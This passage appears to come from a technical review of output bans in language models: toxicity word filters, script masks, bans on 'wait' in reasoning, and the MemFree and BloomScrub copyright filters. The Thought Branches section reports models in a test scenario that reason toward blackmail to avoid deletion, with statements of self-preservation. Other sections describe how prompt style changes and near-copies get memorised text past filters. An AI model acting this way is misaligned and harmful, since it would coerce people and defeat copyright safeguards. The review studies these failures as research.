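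The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a classifier, gave each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful. The table shows the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation and how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Highest toxicity, no filter | With filter | At least one toxic text, no filter | With filter |
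|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.42 | 33% | 27% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.48 | 48% | 43% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.68 | 88% | 81% |

The filter helped only slightly. Further training on non-toxic text worked much better, lowering the highest toxicity to 0.57 for toxic prompts and 0.37 for non-toxic ones.

The results don't show how the remaining toxicity got past the filter. Some of the text may contain listed words in other tokenizations or misspellings, some may contain insults that weren't on the list, and some may express contempt in polite vocabulary. Only the last would be a paraphrase in the strict sense, and Gehman and colleagues didn't count these cases separately. Classifiers like the one they used rely heavily on swearwords, so they may underrate the toxicity of hostile text that has none, which would make a word filter look more effective than it is. They also tend to overrate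 the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority.

The effect was much larger in a later experiment. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) steered a model away from toxic text using its own internal representations. They also tested this steering together with a word filter, using Llama-2 and an especially difficult set of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Without steering or the filter, the average highest toxicity was 0.87. The mildest steering lowered this to 0.83, and adding the filter lowered it to 0.52. With the strongest steering, the filter lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18.

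The prompts may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. One example from Ko and colleagues breaks off after "voices that don't give a", and the model supplied the obvious swearword. Most of the toxicity in such a sentence comes from that word, so a filter can remove it. A threat or a slur against a group can be expressed in many other ways. The two experiments also used different models, and Ko and colleagues didn't test the filter alone.

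The filter made the text much less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 5.7 to 14.2 with mild steering and from 7.2 to 19.7 with strong steering. Steering alone raised it only from 5.3 to 7.2 at the strongest setting.

A filter can also judge the whole text instead of its words. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested a toxicity classifier as a filter on a model's outputs. With this filter, the model produced at least one toxic text in 25 for 31% of toxic prompts and 5% of non-toxic ones. For GPT-2 with the word filter, the figures were 81% and 43%. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but a classifier can catch an insult that contains no listed word.

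### Switching to another language

A list of banned words in one language usually doesn't block their translations. A multilingual model could therefore write a banned English word in French or Chinese, if the context makes that likely enough. Isolated outputs, such as "Тюринг" for "Turing" in the vowel experiment, show that this can happen, but not how often.

The closest larger experiments block a whole language or script while a model writes out its reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model that often mixes languages. When given mathematics problems in Chinese, it mixed English into 77% of its answers. It often switched for a single term, such as "undefined", which is one token and has a precise mathematical meaning. The two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.

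Li and colleagues masked all English words but left mathematical notation available, forcing the model to reason entirely in Chinese. Accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%, but accuracy on 118 problems from the Chinese university entrance examination improved. The researchers suggest that the model handles the examination problems better in Chinese but still tends to switch to English. They also caution that a hard mask may itself reduce performance, so the lack of English may not explain all of the loss on MATH500.

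The ban therefore left most of the model's ability intact, although it removed a language the model normally used. Li and colleagues also intervened at single points to prevent or force a language switch, then compared the final answers. In the larger of their two main data sets, about 85% of some 12,000 interventions didn't change whether the answer was correct. This fits the idea that the model can express the same step in either language. But they didn't check whether the content of a blocked English phrase reappeared in Chinese, and the model could still switch to English a moment after a switch was blocked.

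Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, blocked entire writing systems. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each character in a puzzle either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model has to work out which. Scripts were blocked only during the reasoning, so the model could write its final answer in any script. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

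| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |

When the models had to reason in Chinese characters about puzzles written in English, they still solved 57% of them. Each puzzle involved two to eight people, so random guessing would solve only about 7%. The models must have carried much of the content over into Chinese, unless they did some of the work in the unmasked answer.

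For Hindi, the choice of script mattered far more. Accuracy fell to 5%, no better than guessing, when the mask allowed only Devanagari, the script of Hindi, but rose to 59%, well above the result without a mask, when it allowed only Latin script. Wang and colleagues also mapped the hidden states in each layer to tokens. In the largest of the three models, Latin-script tokens dominated in most layers even when the puzzle was in Hindi, and Devanagari appeared only in the last layers. A ban that moves such a model from Hindi to English may therefore make the content easier for it to express.

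A script mask can't distinguish languages that share an alphabet, and Wang and colleagues didn't report which language the models used under the mask. With a Latin mask, a model given a Hindi puzzle could have reasoned in English or written Hindi in Latin letters. Both studies measured accuracy on mathematics or logic, which is only indirect evidence about content. Neither tested a ban on a single word, where the model can usually use a synonym in the same language and has less need to switch languages.

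For an English-language service, restricting output to Latin script may be a practical partial defence, since it lowered the models' scores on English puzzles by only one percentage point. Applied to all output, the same mask would block "Тюринг" and any translation of a banned word into Chinese characters, but it would still allow "katatonisch" and Russian or Chinese words written in Latin letters.

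## Banning words in a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. They often check a result or try another method, and they tend to begin these passages with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". Much of this checking comes after the model has already found the right answer, and it makes responses slower and more expensive. Several research groups have therefore banned these words to try to shorten the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

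Nobody objects to the word "Wait" itself. The ban is aimed at needless checking, and a model can check its work without announcing it.

### Building the list

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their ban NoWait. To find candidate words, they ran the open model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and collected the most frequent words. The final list has 17 entries, including ordinary words such as "but", "another", "any" and "now". For each model, they then searched the vocabulary for every token containing a listed word, including forms with capitals or a leading space. They removed absurd matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", by hand.

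The variants matter because "wait" often follows another word. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied checks that merely confirm what the model has already written. When such a check began with "But", the next word was "wait" in 38% of cases. Banning only the capitalised token "Wait" would miss all of these.

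A list of banned words made from one model's output may not suit another model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of many models. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but wrote "perhaps", which is not on the NoWait list, 28.1 times.

The NoWait list also leaked. In a sample output in the paper, Qwen3-32B wrote "BUT hold on" and "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH" in capitals, as well as a lower-case "but" directly after a dash. These probably came from word fragments or tokens missing from the list. "Verified" also got through because it doesn't contain "verify". In another sample, QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that also processes images, put the Chinese words 任何 and 另一个 and the Spanish "otros" into English sentences where "any", "another" and "other" belonged.

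### Shorter reasoning, and what it cost

Wang and colleagues ran each model five times on every benchmark. The table shows accuracy without and with the ban, and the change in the number of tokens. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy | Length | AIME 2025 accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | −29% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
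| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | −13% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% → 95.5% | −29% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% → 94.5% | −38% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% → 95.5% | −44% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0% → 72.0% | −10% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

AIME has only 30 problems, and two percentage points amount to three of the 150 attempts, so the small changes in the top three rows could easily be chance. Answers that ran past 32,768 tokens counted as wrong, so a shorter text could raise the score simply because more answers finished.

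The losses of 9 to 17 points in the bottom four rows are harder to dismiss. These are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. Wang and colleagues conclude that they depend more on the banned words than models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The Qwen3 figures support this less strongly than they appear to. Without the ban, the 32-billion-parameter model unexpectedly scored below all three smaller ones, while with the ban the four models rank by size. If the largest model's score without the ban was unusually low, its real loss was larger than the figures show.

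On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 69.2% to 63.1%. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small model that reasons about images, wrote about half as much on four visual benchmarks and lost 3.4 points on average.

Penalties give similar results. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lowered the scores of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction, such as "But" and "maybe". This shortened a small Qwen model's reasoning by 12% to 23% without reducing accuracy. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect on length, so disturbing the text in general does not explain the shorter reasoning.

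Which words are banned also affects accuracy. In *CALM*, banning eight words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B cut the average length from 3,847 to 3,316 tokens but lowered accuracy by two points. Banning only "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", while still allowing connecting words, gave the best result.

One reason for the losses may be that "wait" appears in two situations. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer during reasoning and finds that it often jumps at some point. "Wait" usually leads to a new idea before the jump and to a repeat check after it. To save tokens, an operator would block only the later ones, but a plain ban removes both.

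### Whether the checking stopped

Wang and colleagues measured length and accuracy but did not count checks. Their printed examples show that checking continued under the ban. In the Qwen3-32B sample, the model had to find two numbers from two equations. Without the ban, it derived the answer five times. With the ban, it checked less, but it still wrote "Hold on, before finalizing answer", tested the solution in both equations, and then solved the problem again by another method.

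The shorter text can also omit the argument for the answer, not just repeated checks. In the QvQ-72B-Preview sample, the question is how a pendulum's energy changes after someone adds an object. The original reasoning takes 2,119 tokens and discusses the conservation of energy. The version under the ban takes 445 tokens, describes the video and then gives the correct letter without justifying it. Both versions get the same score if only final answers are graded.

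Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, directly measured whether models checked their work. They applied a sequence ban to about 30 words, including "wait", "maybe" and "I", in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each response contained a check during the reasoning, after the solution, both or neither.

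On school mathematics problems, the ban removed the checks from almost none of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer from 170 to 350. But a prompt instruction to avoid the same words and write formally removed every check from many responses. On another benchmark, the instruction made some of the forbidden words, including "wait", more frequent. The instruction may have discouraged checking by demanding a formal style rather than by forbidding the words.

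This result is compatible with the shorter reasoning that other studies found, because the judge recorded only whether a response contained a check. A model that went from ten checks to one would stay in the same category. The judge may also be unreliable. Kou and colleagues compared automated judgements of revision with human labels and found that a judge can reverse the trend.

Any such judge also needs a definition of checking that doesn't depend on the banned words. Under the instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a step counts as reflection only if it evaluates or revises earlier reasoning, and words like "think" or "so" are not enough. But the step must also contain explicit language about the reasoning, so a model that repeated a calculation without commenting on it would not be counted as checking.

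The accuracy figures from Yu and colleagues are weak evidence of whether the banned words help. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 21.6% without the ban and 23.4% with it. Banning random words instead gave 20.1%, and banning equally frequent words gave 20.5%. But the researchers cut off all responses at 4,096 tokens. When Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it used an average of 13,800 tokens and scored 50.8%. The ban may therefore have helped mainly because more responses finished within the limit.

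### Removing an idea and sampling again

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) removes a whole sentence from the reasoning and tests whether its content comes back. The paper calls the result the sentence's resilience and computes it as follows.

1. Cut the text just before the target sentence and let the model write the rest again.
2. Convert the target and each new sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
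3. Find the new sentence whose embedding is closest to the target's. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the content has returned. Add one to the score, cut the text just before the sentence that brought it back, and sample again from there.
5. If no new sentence is above the threshold, stop. The score is the number of times the content returned.

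The procedure also produces continuations that never contain the content. Macar and colleagues compare the model's final responses in these continuations with its responses when the sentence is present. They use the KL divergence between the two distributions of responses to measure how much the content affects the final response.

The researchers applied this to a test scenario in which the model plays an office assistant that handles email. The emails reveal that an executive is about to delete the assistant and that he is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning texts from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

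Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the least persistent in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them completely hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had a larger effect. When the researchers resampled each sentence only once, all types looked about equally important, because the removed content could return later and mask the effect of removing it.

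Comparing wording would have missed many of these returns. Liu, Shen and colleagues sampled several continuations at a point where a model had written "Wait, let me double-check", and another continuation began "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". A search for the first phrase would not find the second, although the model was about to do the same thing. Sentences with nearly the same wording can also differ in meaning, as in "The answer is 36" and "Is the answer 36?"

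Embeddings don't fully solve this, since they might also rate those last two sentences as similar. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary too. Macar and colleagues set it at the median similarity, so about half of the compared pairs count as similar. The procedure also looks for a sentence's best match in all the text that follows it, so an early sentence has more chances to "return" than a late one. The scores are therefore better for comparing types of sentences than as absolute counts.

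### Cause or accompaniment

A model's output becomes part of its input, so writing "Wait" could make it more likely to check for a mistake. But the model may already be about to check, and "Wait" may just be its usual way to begin. In that case, banning the word changes the opening but not the check that follows.

Writing "wait" clearly affects the text after it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting a single "wait" raised the probability of further "wait" tokens 100-fold across the next 20 positions, although more "wait" tokens don't necessarily mean more checks. There is also evidence that the word and the reasoning after it have a common cause. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found features in a model's hidden states just before "wait" that predict the word and also shape how the model reasons.

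The choice of inserted word seems to matter little. *Believe Your Model* (2026) inserted "wait", "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" wherever a model's confidence dropped sharply, and average accuracy stayed between 66.8% and 67.1%.

Banning "Wait" alone can't show whether a model needs such a phrase to start checking its work. If the model starts its checks with "Hold on" instead, that phrase may now be causing them, or neither phrase may be needed. To separate these cases, a researcher can sample many continuations from the same point, record what each one does and how it begins, add any new opening phrase to the ban, and repeat.

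| As the ban grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Checks stop when "Wait" is blocked | The word helped to cause them |
| Checks return under other phrases and stop when those are blocked too | The model needed some opening phrase, but not this one |
| Checks continue with no opening phrase at all | The words only accompanied them |

The experiment also needs a control with equally frequent, unrelated words, because a long ban list can disrupt reasoning for other reasons.

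The effect of banning a word can differ within a single text. In an example from Liu, Shen and colleagues, a model counts the ways to arrange eight books on a shelf. At one point, all four sampled continuations double-check the reasoning, two of them without "wait". At a later point, one begins "Wait, but in the first approach", while the other three go straight to the result. Blocking "Wait" would probably change little at the first point but prevent a check at the second. Four samples are too few to be sure, but the researchers also found that models assign lower probabilities to the opening words of redundant checks than to those of other checks.

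They used this to design a more selective ban that blocks "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold. With the best settings, this ban shortened the reasoning of five models by 8% to 19%, and average accuracy changed by less than one point.

They also extended the ban to more words, the closest any of these studies comes to searching for substitutes. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four mathematics benchmarks, with a threshold of 0.9.

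| Blocked words | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,238 | 64.9% |
| "wait" | 6,694 | 64.2% |
| "wait", "alternatively" | 6,032 | 63.8% |
| "wait", "alternatively", "but" | 4,606 | 62.4% |

Each word added to the ban shortened the text further, so banning "wait" alone had left a good deal of text that could be removed. But the researchers didn't count the remaining checks, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model had been using the other words as substitutes for "wait" or would have written those passages anyway.

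Models can also reason well with little or no use of "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it. Most models that do use "wait" learned it from training data that contained written reasoning.

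Most tests of these bans have used models from 2025, and newer models may write the banned words less often. Qwen3.8-27B solves 96.4% of MATH-500 problems and writes "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 4.42 for QwQ-32B, the source of the NoWait list.

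## Memorised text under a ban on exact copying

A ban on copying has to cover far more text than a ban on a list of words. Language models memorise some passages of their training data and can reproduce a song lyric, part of a novel or somebody's address when a prompt leads up to it. Nobody can list all these passages by hand, but an operator can ban every sequence of a fixed length that occurs in the training data, so that the model can never repeat more than a few words of it in a row.

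*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced a ban on exact copying called MemFree decoding. It removed almost all exact copies, but the models often wrote the same passage with a letter, a space or a word changed.

### How MemFree works

Before the model is used, the software collects sequences of ten consecutive tokens (10-grams) from the training data and stores them. It then repeats these steps for every token the model writes:

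1. Take the last nine tokens and add the model's most likely next token.
2. Look up the resulting ten-token sequence in the store.
3. If it is there, reduce the token's probability to zero and try the next most likely token.
4. When a token passes, add it to the text.

MemFree is a sequence ban with a very long list. It only needs to check the sequence that ends in the new token, because it has already checked all the earlier ones.

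A simpler method is to let the model finish, compare the whole output with the training data and generate again if it matches. But a model that assigns very high probability to a passage will keep producing it. The check also misses an output that starts with memorised text and then departs from it, because the output doesn't match as a whole.

Ippolito and colleagues say that MemFree is guaranteed to prevent exact copying. But their published code compares token IDs, so, like any ban on token sequences, it doesn't block the same text tokenized differently.

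### Storing a billion sequences

The experiment's models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. Searching all of it at every step would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all starting at 0, and several hash functions that each turn a sequence into a position in the row. To store a sequence, the software sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks whether the bits at its positions are all 1.

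Suppose a filter has twelve bits, all initially 0, and two hash functions that each map a phrase to one position. If "once upon a time" maps to positions 1 and 5, and "a horse to water" maps to positions 3 and 8, storing both phrases sets bits 1, 3, 5 and 8 to 1. If "my cats are cute" maps to positions 3 and 6, bit 6 is still 0, which proves that the phrase was not stored. If it maps to positions 3 and 5 instead, both bits are already 1, so the filter wrongly reports a match.

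A stored sequence always produces a match, because bits in the filter never return to 0. The filter's only possible error is a false match, which makes MemFree block a sequence that was not stored. Apart from these false matches, MemFree lets through any sequence that is not in the filter.

More bits make false matches rarer. For $N$ sequences and a false-match rate of $f$, the filter needs

$$m=\frac{-N\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

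bits. At the rate of about 1% that Ippolito and colleagues used, this is 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. A filter for every 10-gram in the Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes. They kept only those that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences.

The software checks at least one candidate for every token, so a 1% false-positive rate would block at least one harmless first choice in about 40% of 50-token texts ($1-0.99^{50}$). In ordinary prose, the next most likely word often works just as well.

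Correct matches can be unwanted too, because some ten-token sequences are common phrases or names. The filter blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and the full titles of some American laws. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks against the filter. In a benchmark of US bill summaries, 88.6% of the answers contained at least one blocked sequence, compared with 18.5% in a benchmark of news summaries.

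The filter causes more problems in other languages, because ten tokens in the models' English-based vocabulary may cover only two or three foreign words. For example, it blocked the German phrase "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman"). In a task of describing facts in sentences, the filter matched 42.9% of the sequences in the Russian answers, compared with 4.7% in the English ones.

### What the models wrote instead

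Ippolito and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on 30,000 passages from the Pile, grouped by how often each one occurs there. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and generated the next 50 with greedy decoding.

Without a ban, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With MemFree, it reproduced four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile and so weren't in the filter.

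A ban on ten-token sequences still allows the model to copy nine tokens in a row. When the software blocks the next token of a memorised passage, the model writes a different one. For the next nine steps, the ten-token window includes this changed token and doesn't match the passage. In a 50-token continuation, the model therefore has to change only five tokens and can copy the other 45.

The experiment fits this pattern. Blocks were especially common at the first and tenth tokens after the prompt, and most continuations needed fewer than five changes.

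The changes were often tiny. After "California Department of Fish and", the software blocked "Wildlife" and then "Game", which was part of the department's former name. The model then wrote "Wild" followed by "ife". In other samples, "claim" became "claims", "least" became "lest" and "French Quarter" became "French quarter". Some models replaced "and" with "&amp;".

Other samples had better substitutes. When the software blocked both "said" and "replied", the model wrote "answered", which reads well but changes only one word of the passage. Even several changes may not be enough to protect privacy. In one sample of web code, the ban changed the start of a link, but the model still wrote out the email address that followed.

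### How close a near-copy is

To measure near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues compared each output with the original continuation in two ways. The first is BLEU, the score used for translations in the Czech experiments, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the original. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score. The second measure is edit similarity. If $d$ is the edit distance between texts $x$ and $y$, it is

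$$1-\frac{d}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

The two measures can give very different scores. The table shows scores calculated for hypothetical copies of a 50-word passage of about 300 characters, with changes at regular intervals starting from the first word.

| Change to the copy | Longest copied run | BLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter wrong in every tenth word | 9 words | 0.76 | 0.98 |
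| Every tenth word replaced | 9 words | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| One letter wrong in every sixth word | 5 words | 0.55 | 0.97 |

BLEU counts a misspelled word as completely wrong, and the misspelling also prevents matches for the longer word sequences that contain it. A misspelling barely lowers edit similarity. Both measures give low scores to a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but few of the words.

Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. In outputs written without any ban, they found up to twice as many memorised passages with this threshold as with exact matching.

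They caution that this threshold may miss some copies and count some passages that a human judge would not consider copies. Every example they read that scored above 0.75 looked clearly memorised to them, but so did some that scored lower. In the last row of the table, for example, a text that copies 41 of 50 words scores only 0.55.

MemFree made outputs less similar to the original text at every model size, with the largest reduction for passages that occur often in the Pile. Without a ban, larger models reproduced the original more closely. With MemFree, BLEU stayed at about 0.6 at every size, still a considerable overlap. Many of the closest remaining copies were lists of numbers, such as a count from 293 to 312 with a few digits changed.

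In some cases the ban brought the output closer to the original. Most of these increases were trivial, but for 0.16% of samples the similarity rose by more than 0.1. This could happen when the unrestricted model would have switched from the passage to another common phrase. If the ban blocks that phrase, the next most likely token may be the one from the original.

### Copilot and its filter

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot already had a filter of this kind in 2022. It compared each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. According to GitHub's description at the time, it hid matches and near matches, ignoring differences in spacing.

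Ippolito and colleagues turned on Copilot's filter and asked it to continue well-known pieces of public code. Copilot stopped when the prompt was unchanged. When they changed the prompt's style, for example by naming the variables in French, Copilot often continued in the new style and reproduced the rest of the code. The result did the same thing as the original but no longer matched it character for character.

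Copilot also produced near-copies from unchanged prompts. In a common software licence, it wrote "redistribut" and put "as" and "or" in capitals. In other cases it changed the spacing, which the filter was supposed to ignore. The researchers suspect it replaced tabs with spaces. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often the filter failed.

The researchers then checked whether large models for ordinary text can do the same. They gave versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the first 100 words of licences, speeches, novels and lyrics, either unchanged or with doubled spaces, all lowercase letters or all capitals. With 42 open-source licences, the newer GPT-3 version produced a memorised continuation for 30 of the unchanged prompts, 25 with doubled spaces, 25 in lowercase and 13 in capitals. The outputs followed the style of the prompt, so a filter that compared exact characters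 would have missed many of them. The models ran without such a filter, so the test did not measure how much memorised text would get past one.

GitHub now describes a similar check. Copilot compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, and either discards a match or shows it with a reference to the source. Some Copilot products can't block matches, according to GitHub's instructions for finding these references. GitHub's description of the check doesn't define how close a suggestion has to be to count as a match.

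The check can also miss copies of code that is not in its index. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it can lack recent code, and it excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure counts only what the check detects, so it is a poor guide to the number of near-copies.

### Later copyright filters

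Wei, Shi and colleagues compared MemFree with several other defences in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). Their benchmark, CoTaEval, uses eight measures of copying. Two find the longest exact match, five detect near-duplicates, for example by adding up all matching runs of more than three words, and one uses embeddings to compare the texts' meaning.

The tests covered news articles and books. In one setting, the protected text was in the prompt, as when a chatbot answers from a web page it has retrieved. In the other, the researchers had trained the model on the articles. MemFree shortened exact matches well but was much less effective against near-duplicates.

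In a report about a tropical storm, the output followed the original closely but had errors such as "issed" and "issueda". The ban also changed "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". A near-copy can therefore be worse than an exact one, because it keeps the article's wording but gets the facts wrong. MemFree also changed $12,000 to "$12,00" in the answer to an unrelated arithmetic question.

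Part of the problem was that the data set stored the articles with a space before every comma, as in "Belize ,", while the model punctuated normally. Each comma could therefore break a match even when the model had copied every word. A filter that ignored punctuation and spacing would have caught these cases, but not "issed".

Banning shorter sequences made copying harder but also had greater drawbacks. Wei and colleagues tried lengths of 6, 12 and 24. They compared these by calculating how often each version beat a randomly chosen alternative on a random measure and example.

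| Length of banned sequences | Beats another version | Score on questions about the articles |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.2% | 53.9 |
| 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 |
| 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 |
| 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 |

None of the three lengths reliably prevented near-duplicates or texts with the same meaning. For one article about maternal deaths in Peru, MemFree cut the longest shared run from 139 words to four, but the similarity in meaning fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. This may not be a failure, because copyright law in the United States doesn't protect facts, and any two reports about the same events will be similar in meaning.

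In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define a copy more narrowly, as any exact quotation of more than 50 or 100 characters from anywhere in the protected collection, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Their system, BloomScrub, also uses a Bloom filter, but it checks the finished text instead of blocking tokens.

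The filter stores every 25-character sequence in the collection. The software moves through the output one character at a time and merges overlapping matches, so 76 matches in a row make a 100-character quotation. If a quotation is too long, a second model receives the list of quoted passages and rewrites the text. The process repeats up to a set limit. If a long quotation remains, the system can refuse to answer.

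Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Llama model they had trained on news articles. Without a defence, about 20% of its outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.0% for one collection and 0.1% for the other. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% and 5.6% of outputs, and refusals removed those too. Some of the remaining quotations were hard to avoid, such as the 62-character name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints".

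By this definition, a passage with a misspelling every 40 characters would count as free of copying. BloomScrub changed the text more than that. Its second model rewrote whole sentences, which raised the edit distance from the original far more than MemFree did. But the guarantee covers only exact quotations, and Zhang and colleagues describe paraphrased copying as an unsolved problem.

### Books and near-copies without a ban

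Research shows that models often produce near-copies of memorised books even when no filter forces them to change the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models, counting only exact continuations of 50 tokens, and found that memorisation varied widely. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books.

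Exact matching is too strict for longer texts, because a single changed word would disqualify a whole chapter. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore count blocks of at least 100 matching words in the original order. They join neighbouring matches across small gaps but don't count the words in the gaps. By this measure, they obtained long passages from four commercial models, including nearly complete books in a few cases.

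In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) again tested 50-token continuations but also counted near-copies, which differ from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements. They gave the model the preceding 50 tokens and counted a passage as extractable if the estimated total probability of the original and all its near-copies was at least 0.1%.

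The software estimates the risk by running a beam search with 20 candidates and adding up the probabilities of the results that are close enough to the original. This method may miss some near-copies, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true risk.

A Llama model had a 14% chance of writing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 72% chance of writing an exact copy or a near-copy. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-copies raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Exact matching therefore missed about 45% of the extractable passages, close to the upper figure from 2022. Rates were near zero for articles written after the model's training, so the increase wasn't just due to chance resemblances.

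The gap grew with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact original had no chance of appearing under the sampling settings, so a filter that compared whole 50-token passages would never have blocked the near-copies. MemFree would have blocked many of them, because a passage with one or two changes still contains long copied runs.

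The differences were typically in spacing, spelling and punctuation. In one case, the model put a space after the dash in "money—that", and its near-copies had a combined probability of 78%. Cooper and colleagues suggest some of these differences may come from training on several editions of the same book. If so, some of the near-copies are exact copies of another edition, and a filter built from only one edition would miss them.

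## Enforcing a ban on the text instead of the tokens

Token bans and sequence bans leak because they compare token IDs, and many different IDs can spell the same text. Software that checks the text instead can stop all literal leaks. It can block any token that would complete the banned string before each step, or it can let the model write the string, then delete it and sample again. The two methods differ greatly in what the model writes instead.

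### Tracking the letters

Suppose an operator bans the string "cat". The software only has to track how much of "cat" the text currently ends with (nothing, "c" or "ca"). A finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states, can do this by reading one character at a time and updating its state after each.

| Text ends with | Next is "c" | Next is "a" | Next is "t" | Next is anything else |
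|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0: no part of "cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 1: "c" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2: "ca" | 1 | 0 | banned | 0 |

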